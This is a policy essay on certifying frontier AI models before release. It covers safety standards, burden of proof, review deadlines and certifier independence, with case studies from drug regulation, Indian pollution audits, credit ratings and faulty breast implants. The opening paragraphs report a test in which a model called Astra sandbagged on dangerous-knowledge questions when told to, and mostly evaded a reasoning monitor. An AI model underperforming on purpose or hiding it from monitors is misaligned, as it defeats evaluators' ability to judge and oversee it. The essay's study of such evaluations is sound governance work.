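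This matters most to a certifier if a model underperforms on purpose, because a low score would get it certified. OpenAI tested whether it would notice by instructing Astra to do badly on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

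This experiment showed that Astra can do this when told to. When the instructions mentioned a monitor without asking Astra to evade it, the model made no effort to hide that it was underperforming. In 2025, METR relied partly on GPT-5's reasoning to judge that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, but this result means the same check would be much less informative for Astra. A certifier can still look for scores that are out of line with the model's other abilities or with its predecessor's scores. For example, Astra scored zero on a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a flaw in the test, but a certifier should look for it before counting the zero as evidence of safety.

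Better behaviour in tests has also become ambiguous. In June, METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaved much less in most of its tests and was much better at evading monitors when told to. OpenAI attributes the improved behaviour to better alignment, and it may well be right. A certifier could not settle the question by querying the model more. It would need to see how the developer trained the model, whether that training rewarded hiding problems, and what happened when staff used the model. Most examiners cannot see all of this today.

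## Setting the standard and deciding whether a model passes

When testing ends, the certifier has scores, a record of attacks on the safeguards and a list of unanswered questions. It needs a rule for turning these into a verdict, and different rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same results.

### Four possible standards

Suppose the testers have found that the flaw-finding model can break into a well-defended network without help. The model's filters and account checks stopped everything five specialists tried over three weeks. The developer expects customers to use the model to prevent billions of dollars in losses from break-ins.

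| Standard | What the certifier asks | Verdict if sold as a service | Verdict if the weights are published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability threshold | Can the model do this dangerous thing? | Refuse | Refuse |
| Adequate safeguards | Could a user get the model to do it? | Pass | Refuse, since users can remove the safeguards |
| Written safety argument | Has the developer shown, step by step, that this release is safe? | Depends on the weakest step | Almost certainly refuse |
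| Benefit against risk | Do the expected benefits exceed the expected catastrophic harm? | Probably pass | Depends on the estimates |

A capability threshold is the easiest standard to apply, because one successful attack is enough to show that a model exceeds it. But a threshold would keep the flaw-finding model from hospitals that want to repair their software, however good the model's safeguards were. A numerical limit also gives developers a reason to submit a model that scores just under it. And some dangers have no agreed measure. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews a legislative blueprint that OpenAI published in June and finds no settled methods for measuring loss of control or AI that speeds up its own development. Thresholds make most sense for models with published weights, because their developers can't rely on filters or account checks.

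A safeguards standard has to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. If it only requires "adequate" safeguards, one certifier could test against a teenager and another against a foreign intelligence service, and they could reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. A usable standard would require, for example, that five specialists with three weeks and $1 million of computing be unable to get the model's help with a serious attack.

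The written argument, usually called a safety case, starts from a claim about one release. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For the flaw-finding model, the claim might be that selling it to checked customers will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer would support this by arguing that criminals can't open accounts, that the filters would stop most of any who did, and that staff would notice the rest before they did much damage. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But a criminal who stole a hospital's account would get past the customer check and might also look normal to the monitoring staff. A certifier reading the argument can find this common weakness, which separate tests of each layer would miss. However, the developer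 writes the document and naturally looks for evidence in its favour, so the certifier must be free to test any step.

The FRONTIER Act weighs benefit against risk. An IVO would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In symbols, with expected benefits B, a probability p of catastrophe and a loss L, the model is acceptable if

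B > p × L

If the flaw-finding model's benefits are worth $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, the model is acceptable as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2.5%. But no available test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so the verdict would depend on someone's judgement.

An advantage of this standard is that it counts the benefits lost if a model is refused. Doctors accept dangerous cancer drugs for the same reason. But a cancer patient bears the risk and gets the benefit, while a hospital that loses its records to the flaw-finding model may never have used it. The formula also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful. If the benefits rose to $20 billion, it would allow up to a 10% chance of the same catastrophe.

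The definition also compares totals, so it can excuse a developer from cheap precautions. Suppose p is 2% and a $10 million monitoring system would cut it to 1%. The system would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, yet the model is acceptable without it. The bill has the IVO recommend corrections "necessary" to reach the acceptable level, which this model has already reached. A better rule would also require any safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

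The bill's definition of catastrophic risk has a well-drafted exclusion for information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend its chatbot's advice on making a weapon by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives it. If other models counted as sources, each careless release would lower the standard for later models.

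The bill leaves the method of weighing benefits mostly open. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements, and each firm applying to be an IVO would submit its own benchmarks and methods for approval. Two licensed firms could therefore value the same benefits quite differently, and the security engineers who staff an IVO may know little about forecasting them.

Regulators will have to revise any of these standards as models change. Khan warns that a body that can freely rewrite its own standards is open to continuous influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. Public consultation and written reasons reduce this danger and let companies plan ahead. The FRONTIER Act requires the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which includes both but can take months, and the standard may be out of date in the meantime.

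The best design would probably combine the four. The capability tests would determine how strong the safeguards must be, the regulator would specify the attacker, and the developer would write the argument connecting the evidence to the planned release. Estimates of benefit could inform which customers get access, but they shouldn't justify weak safeguards.

### Who has to prove what

A law must specify who produces the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and these need not be the same party. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer has to open its records to the IVO and respond to the IVO's recommendations, so the developer produces most of the evidence. But if the evidence doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous, the developer can keep selling the model.

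To stop them, the Secretary of Commerce must find an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the facts, but it lapses within 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the developer asks for a hearing on the provisional order, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. This is a fairly light burden, since the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and a court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The bill makes it easy for the government to defend an order, but favors the developer until the government issues one.

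American drug law counts a gap in the evidence against the company. As the U.S. Supreme Court (1973) explained, the 1962 amendments require the FDA to refuse a drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it works.

When measurements of a model's capabilities are uncertain, whether it passes can depend on who has the burden of proof. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. If a law barred the release of models with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, Sol would fail if the developer had to prove that it was below the limit, but pass if the government had to prove that it was not.

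The fairest response to missing evidence depends on why it is missing. If the developer withheld records, the certifier should assume they would have hurt the developer's case, because otherwise developers would benefit from withholding damaging records. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to describe any material limit on its access, and a company that denies access risks a fine, but limited access does not by itself lead to an unfavourable finding. If the certifier had the records but lacked the staff to read them, the developer isn't at fault, and the certifier should get more time.

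Deciding what to do is much harder when nobody knows how to produce the evidence. A rule requiring developers to prove that their models will never escape human control would currently stop every frontier release. Some people may think the danger is great enough to justify that, but the legislature should then vote openly for a pause instead of creating one through a standard of proof. Ignoring the question would let every model through. A middle course is to grant a narrow certificate, such as one that bars the model from running unattended for more than an hour, and widen it as the methods improve.

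Vague terms also cause trouble. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. She expects a similar problem with the blueprint's term "critical safety incident", because a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Until a regulator defines such terms, neither side can know what it has to prove.

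### A worked example

Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 10 would cause mass harm if released. If the certifier catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones, it stops 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. The other 83 pass, including 2 dangerous ones.

The table compares this certifier with a weaker one that catches only 40%, which is a realistic possibility given how easily tests understate what a model can do. It also shows what happens if 30% of reviews run out of time. (The fractions are averages over many groups of 100.)

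| Situation | Models released | Dangerous models released | Dangerous share | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Catches 80% | 83 | 2 | 2.4% | 9 |
| Catches 40% | 87 | 6 | 6.9% | 9 |
| Catches 80%; 30% unfinished and released by default | 88.1 | 4.4 | 5.0% | 6.3 |
| Catches 80%; 30% unfinished and kept off the market | 58.1 | 1.4 | 2.4% | 33.3 |

Default approval raises the number of dangerous models that a good certifier lets through from 2 to 4.4. Three of the 30 models with unfinished reviews are dangerous, and all three go on sale. Keeping unfinished models off the market would stop those three but would also hold back 27 safe ones, at least until the certifier caught up. Someone who thinks preventing three dangerous releases doesn't justify 27 delays will prefer default approval, though hiring enough reviewers would avoid the choice.

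More than half of the good certifier's refusals (9 of 17) are mistakes, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones. That share would rise if dangerous models were rarer. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the same certifier would refuse about 10 safe models for every 0.8 dangerous ones. Developers could then truthfully complain that over 90% of refusals were wrong, though the certifier might still be worth having.

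Whether 2 dangerous models in 83 is acceptable depends on the costs of each error. Let H be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of holding back a safe one. Among the models that pass, there are 81 safe ones for every 2 dangerous ones, so releasing them does more good than harm only if

81 × C > 2 × H

or, dividing both sides by 2C, if H is less than 40.5 times C. If holding back a safe model costs $50 million, H has to be below about $2 billion. With higher stakes, a clean result from this certifier isn't enough evidence to justify a release. The certifier would then need better tests, or it would have to refuse nearly everything.

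Better tests let a certifier catch more dangerous models and refuse fewer safe ones, so a stricter pass mark can't replace them. A certifier that refused at the slightest doubt might catch 95% of dangerous models, but if it also refused 40% of the safe ones, it would hold back 36 of 90 safe models to let through 1.5 fewer dangerous ones than before.

A release gate also can't prevent harm that happens before release, for example through theft of the weights or the developer's own use of the model. Let q be the share of all harm that arises before release, u the share of reviews that run out of time and end in default approval, and s the share of dangerous models that a finished review catches. The gate can affect only the remaining 1 − q of the harm. Within that, it works only where the certifier finishes the review (1 − u) and catches the danger (s). The share of harm prevented is therefore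 roughly

(1 − q) × (1 − u) × s

With q = 0.4, u = 0.3 and s = 0.8, this is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336, or about 34%. The value of q is only an assumption, but at that value even a perfect certifier that always finished on time would prevent at most 60% of the harm. Finishing every review would raise the total from 34% to 48%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 42%. With these numbers, a regulator should fund more reviewers before it funds better tests.

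The formula makes several assumptions that could be badly wrong:

- Every dangerous model does equal harm. If the worst models are also the hardest to catch, perhaps because they can underperform in tests on purpose, the true figure is lower.
- Reviews of safe and dangerous models are equally likely to run out of time. New and complicated models probably take longest. If 60% of the reviews of dangerous models went unfinished, the gate would prevent only 19% of the harm.
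- A refusal is final. In practice, a rival may soon release something similar, or the developer may apply again. An unchanged dangerous model with an independent 20% chance of passing each time would have a 49% chance of passing within three attempts, so a certifier should demand a real change before it looks again.
- Developers behave as they would without a gate. Some would strengthen their safeguards before applying, which would prevent harm without any refusal. This could make the true figure much higher.
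- A certified model stays the same after release.

The formula also ignores the cost of refusals, so it can't show whether a gate is worth having.

### Default approval and the evidence from drug deadlines

Default approval makes the effect of required certification depend on the agency's staffing. Its supporters fairly worry that a slow agency could otherwise block a product by doing nothing, since an official who never answers can't be shown to have answered wrongly. In OpenAI's blueprint, the government evaluator can't block a release at all, and the developer may proceed if the evaluation isn't finished in time. Khan concludes that such a review constrains developers only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity. If a certifier needs 50 specialists to finish its reviews and has 35, about 30% of the reviews will go unfinished unless it examines every model less thoroughly.

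Default approval also rewards a developer for slowing the certifier down. The company with the flaw-finding model could take a long time to answer questions or apply in the same week as three rivals. If models stayed off the market until their reviews were finished, the company would want to answer quickly.

The United States tried this rule in its 1938 drug law, under which an application took effect automatically when the FDA's 60 days ran out, as an FDA history explains. Margaret Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, counted this among the law's serious shortcomings, according to an account the FDA wrote for consumers. The rule nearly let thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In 1962 Congress replaced the rule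 with a requirement that the agency make an explicit decision.

Deadlines came back in a weaker form in 1992, when drug companies agreed to pay fees for faster reviews. The FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within a set time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars, but companies still could not sell a drug until the agency approved it. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the result.

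Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, tested the claim again over a longer period, starting with the timing of 1,034 new drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Among urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, those still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary drugs from 12 months to 10, the peak moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

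They then followed 337 drugs from the deadline era to see which had problems after approval. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and urgency, the company's experience and the year. The last-minute approvals had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers cut short the final discussions about warnings and dosage. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and costs the agency money, while the harm from a poor approval may take years to appear.

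FDA staff replied again in *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli), arguing that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) used the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs and also found no link. But only 11 of those drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new serious warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The small number of withdrawals is also a reason to distrust the precision of Carpenter's 6.92.

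Two studies by other researchers support Carpenter's side. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 3.05. The paper counted milder events than the FDA staff did, including official safety announcements, which may explain the different result. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so a quick review is not dangerous in itself. The FDA probably finishes easy cases early and takes until the deadline on difficult ones.

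That suggests all these findings could arise simply because difficult drugs are both slower to review and more likely to cause trouble. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) largely avoids this problem by comparing drugs according to when in the year they were approved. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators granted 18.64% of approvals in December, more than double the share of an average month. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before the Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported adverse effects, though by the available measures they were no more novel or complex than others. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, since widely used drugs collect more of them.

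The studies leave little doubt that deadlines affect when regulators decide. Deadlines probably also make some decisions worse, but how much worse is uncertain. The evidence bears only indirectly on default approval, because none of these drugs went on sale just because a deadline had passed. An AI certifier under default approval would face the same pressure to finish, and any model it hadn't finished reviewing by the deadline would be approved for release. It might have 30 days for a review, whereas the FDA had six months or more.

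A legislature that wants to prevent endless reviews has better options. It could let the certifier pause the deadline while it waits for the developer's answers, as Kelsey did in effect. It could require a public explanation for every late review, or refund the developer's fee. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a rush get another review before final approval. An AI model whose review ran late could go to a few vetted customers until the certifier finished, which would limit the damage from both kinds of mistake.

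### What refusal and delay cost

Even a certifier that never refused a safe model would burden developers by making them wait. A drug can sell for a decade or more, but a frontier model may be out of date in six months, and a two-month review would take up a third of that time. In the worked example, a one-month review would delay the 90 safe models by a total of 90 months. If each of the 9 wrongful refusals took another four months to correct, they would add only 36 months. Faster reviews may therefore reduce the burden on developers more than fewer wrongful refusals would.

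Delaying a release can also hurt the people certification is meant to protect. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer, who wants mandatory reviews, also wants local officials to have up-to-date tools for defending infrastructure such as water systems and hospitals. These aims conflict when the best defensive tool is a new model awaiting review. If a certifier held a model as capable as Mythos Preview for 60 days, nobody outside the company could use it to find flaws the way Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview. Attackers would still have older models and, within months, open-weight models with the same new capability. Refusing certification helps most if defenders can use the delay to repair their systems, so it makes little sense to withhold the model from them too.

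Required certification can also protect established companies from competition. Khan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. Suppose certification costs $5 million and takes two months. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford this and keep selling its last certified model while it waited. A start-up with only one model would have nothing to sell in the meantime, and a wrongful refusal might bankrupt it.

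Exempting small companies from certification would spare them the burden but reduce safety, since a start-up's model can hack a hospital as easily as anyone else's. Public funding for their reviews, or fees that rise with revenue, would be safer. The certifier could also publish its criteria early enough for newcomers to design their models to meet them.

These losses are hard to measure. Cohen and colleagues estimated very roughly that rushed drug reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not say whether the rushing did more harm than good, because their data did not show how much patients benefited. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty approval may give patients a useful drug sooner. An AI certifier will have the same difficulty, because nobody can count the break-ins that a refused model would have prevented. The certifier could learn something by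 recording its reasons for each refusal and checking what happened when a similar model was released elsewhere. If several such models caused no harm, its standard was probably too strict.

If a certifier can only allow full release or none, every mistake does as much harm as possible. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are more flexible, since they can restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access and can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. A certifier with the same options could approve the flaw-finding model for hospitals and software maintainers while still testing the public version.

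## Whether certifiers have a reason to look hard

A certifier that could catch 80% of dangerous models may catch far fewer in practice, because a thorough examination costs money and refusing a model can lose the certifier a client. Under most designs that rely on private firms, the developer chooses and pays the certifier. If one firm refuses to certify the flaw-finding model, the developer can hire a more lenient one. If the firm passes the model and criminals use it against a hospital, investigators would have to establish that the criminals used AI, identify the model, and show that a careful examiner would have foreseen the attack. They may never manage this, and the certifier would then face no consequences for the false pass.

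### What a refusal costs the certifier

Suppose the certifier already knows that the flaw-finding model is dangerous. Let F be the future fees it would lose by refusing a certificate, c the chance that someone traces a false pass back to it, and P what it would then lose in fines, damages and other business. Purely as a matter of money, refusing pays only if

c × P > F

If refusing certification would lose a certifier $20 million in future fees, and wrongly granting it carries a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed $400 million for refusing to pay. A firm worth $50 million would go bankrupt before losing that much, whatever fine the law sets. For a firm of that size, refusing would pay only if the chance of exposure were above 40%.

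Usually the certifier doesn't know yet whether the model is dangerous and has to decide how hard to look. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and a thorough examination would find the danger 80% of the time. If a false pass has a 5% chance of exposure and exposure would cost $50 million, a thorough examination saves the certifier on average at most

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 × $50 million = $200,000

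The Institute for Progress estimates that each specialist costs $350,000 a year, so twenty working for a month would cost about $580,000. The certifier would be better off financially doing a cursory examination.

Even $200,000 is too high for a certifier that depends on the developer's business, because that figure leaves out the cost of refusing. If refusing would lose it $20 million, and a false pass carries an expected penalty of only $2.5 million (5% of $50 million), the certifier would pass the model whatever it found, so it would gain nothing from looking. If its staff found a danger, they would also have to choose between lying and losing the client, and a cursory examination lets them avoid that choice. It is also legally safer, because it is hard to prove that someone should have run one more test, whereas a lie can be proved with an email.

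Real examiners care about their work and about the people a dangerous model could hurt. The sums describe a pressure on them and don't predict what each one will do. There is good evidence from outside AI on how strong that pressure is in practice.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

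Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants that reported paying anything paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them.

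The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly left 240 of them under the old system and put the other 233 under a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
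- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the original visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the surprise readings put 59% of them over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the surprise readings. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

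Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues estimate very tentatively that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 of benefits.

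Because the first three changes came as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no re-checks could keep the money, and one who faced re-checks but still needed the plant to rehire him would profit from a reputation for leniency. There is some separate evidence for the bonus because it came later. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonus began. The new system didn't end false reporting, and two years may be too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

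In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and that the plant pays a fixed price.

The trial is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an examiner affects what the examiner reports, but weaker evidence that the same reform would work as well for AI. A second team can measure soot with the same instrument and get close to the right answer, but a second team that finds nothing wrong with the flaw-finding model may have missed the same thing as the first. Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms, many more than AI is likely to have soon.

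### Credit ratings before 2008

Unlike the small firms that audited pollution in Gujarat, credit-rating agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's had famous names to protect. The companies that issued bonds paid them to grade the risk. Before the financial crisis of 2008, much of the agencies' growth came from rating bonds backed by home loans, and from rating CDOs, more complicated securities built partly out of such bonds. The three largest agencies' revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The ratings collapsed in 2007 and 2008, when Moody's made 36,346 downgrades of such securities, nearly a third of them from AAA, the top grade, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) in *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

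The *Statement of Facts*, a U.S. Department of Justice account of S&P's conduct that the company later agreed to, describes commercial pressure on its analysts. In 2004 S&P was updating the model it used to rate CDOs. The head of the CDO group set a goal of raising some ratings by two or three notches to win market share, and he resisted changes proposed by a senior analyst because he thought they would hurt business. S&P slowed the launch after an investment bank complained in July 2005 that, with the new version, S&P would lose its advantage over its rivals Moody's and Fitch on some securities.

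The monitoring of old ratings went much the same way. In February 2007 the staff who tracked home-loan bonds recommended a public warning on parts of about 30 deals. A committee that included people from the group rating new bonds approved warnings on 11. The head of the monitoring team wrote at the time that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues recalled her complaining regularly that executives blocked downgrades for fear of losing business. Until July, S&P kept rating new CDOs without adjusting for the downgrades it expected. That month it put 612 classes of bonds on watch in one day.

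No court ruled on whether this was fraud. In 2015, S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*). It agreed to the statement of facts but, according to PBS, did not have to admit wrongdoing. The payment came about eight years after the ratings failed, and the agencies had earned several times as much in a single year.

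The agencies have a partial defence. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis* quotes S&P as saying that, like many others, it did not foresee how fast and far the housing market would fall. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that ratings of ordinary corporate bonds reportedly held up better, though issuers generally pay for those too. Being paid by the issuer is therefore not enough to corrupt a rating. It probably does more damage when the product is new and complicated, because a generous judgement is then hard to tell from an honest one. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

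Frontier models are much more like CDOs than corporate bonds because they are new, few people can check a certifier's work, and a handful of clients would provide most of its revenue.

In the U.S. Code (2010), Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set up a system to stop issuers of such complex securities from choosing who rates them, but only as the SEC judged necessary or appropriate. SEC staff then wrote a study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012). According to the law firm Orrick, it set out three options and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. In 2024, issuers still typically paid for ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a statute leaves independence to a later rule, the regulator may never adopt one.

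### The PIP breast implants

S&P's analysts saw the problem, but their managers overruled them. The certifier of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did not notice that PIP was filling breast implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants before the product left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

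European law required a private certifier, known as a notified body, to check the quality system of a company like PIP. Manufacturers appointed their own certifier, and PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to Brick Court Chambers, a group of barristers, a woman who sued in Germany for €40,000 argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV replied that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

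The courts took more than a decade to settle how hard TÜV should have looked. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable and ordered it to pay about $3,300 to each of 1,700 women. An appeal court reversed this in July 2015, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the German case that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine the maker's business records. But the court said that if there was evidence that a device might break the rules, the body had to take all the steps necessary to investigate.

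France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, applied that test in October 2018 and overturned the 2015 ruling. According to Jones Day (2019), it did so because TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials, and further investigation might have revealed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The French appeal courts still disagreed with each other. In 2021 the Paris court dismissed many claims, including those of all women who received implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

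The Cour de cassation issued four more decisions in May 2023. One of them, *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), partly overturned an appeal ruling. It cites the lower court's findings that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancies in the stock records at an audit in November 2004. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) report in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that two decisions in 2024 confirmed that the certifier could be liable, because it should have made surprise inspections or inspections prompted by the facts. PIP had also deceived TÜV, and the criminal courts recognized TÜV as a victim when they convicted PIP's executives, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

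None of these rulings found that TÜV went easy on PIP to keep its business, so we can learn little from the case about payment and much more about duties. If a certifier must investigate only when it has seen warning signs, it can reduce its legal risk by looking less closely. A law on AI could avoid this by listing checks that the certifier must make in every case. For instance, it could require the certifier to compare the developer's computing bills with the training runs the developer has disclosed, much like comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales.

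### Payment and independence in the AI proposals

The FRONTIER Act would repeat the basic arrangement of all three cases by having a very large developer choose and retain its own IVO. An IVO can't refuse a release under the bill, so the equivalent is an unfavourable report. Nothing in the July text stops the developer from switching to another IVO after receiving one. Sexton warns that IVOs paid by the laboratories could become rubber stamps if the system is badly designed.

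The bill addresses conflicts of interest unevenly. The House text sets two firm rules for the auditor who checks each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Neither rule applies to IVOs, which have the more important job. The Under Secretary must write conflict rules for them within 180 days, covering their sources of funding and their staff. An applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the lead partner must certify in each report that the IVO is free of conflicts. The Under Secretary could copy the two auditor rules, but the SEC's experience with assigned ratings suggests that Congress should apply them to IVOs in the bill, although the FRONTIER Act does set a deadline.

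Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's draft also lets laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. The technology news site TechCrunch questioned how this would prevent influence. The condition would stop a developer from offering $5 million for a pass and nothing for a refusal. But the evaluator would still know that it could lose next year's contract by refusing, and all the lost fees in the calculation above are future fees.

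Examiners who come from AI companies may also own shares in them. If an examiner still owns $2 million of shares in the company with the flaw-finding model, and an unfavourable report would reduce their value by 5%, that report would cost the examiner $100,000. An examiner with shares in a rival would have a reason to be too harsh. A ban on financial interests between the two firms might not cover an employee's own shares, so the rule should require examiners to sell them or stay off the case. Because shares in a private company can be hard to sell, a strict rule would exclude some of the most capable people.

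Dependence on the developer for access is less obvious. Voluntary testers such as METR can examine an unreleased model only if the developer invites them, and they may not be invited back after a harsh report. An IVO's legal right of access would remove most of this problem, though a developer could still take a week to answer a critical IVO's questions when it would answer a friendly one's within an hour.

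### Whether reputation and competition are enough

Supporters of private verification argue that certifiers will work carefully to protect their reputations, because one that certified a model later used in a disaster would lose every client. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the idea, wants verifiers to compete, to answer for real-world outcomes, and to lose their licences when their work proves inadequate.

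The FRONTIER Act would give this threat some force. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model it verified fails to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep the licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to carry it out. This standard is demanding because the IVO can't excuse itself by saying that it followed the usual procedure. The Under Secretary could also act on a failed re-test, without waiting for a disaster.

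How well the threat works depends on the number of clients. Suppose an IVO has n clients who each bring in the same fees, F. Giving one of them an unfavourable report loses F, and losing the licence loses n × F. Honesty pays if c × n × F is greater than F, which simplifies to

c > 1/n

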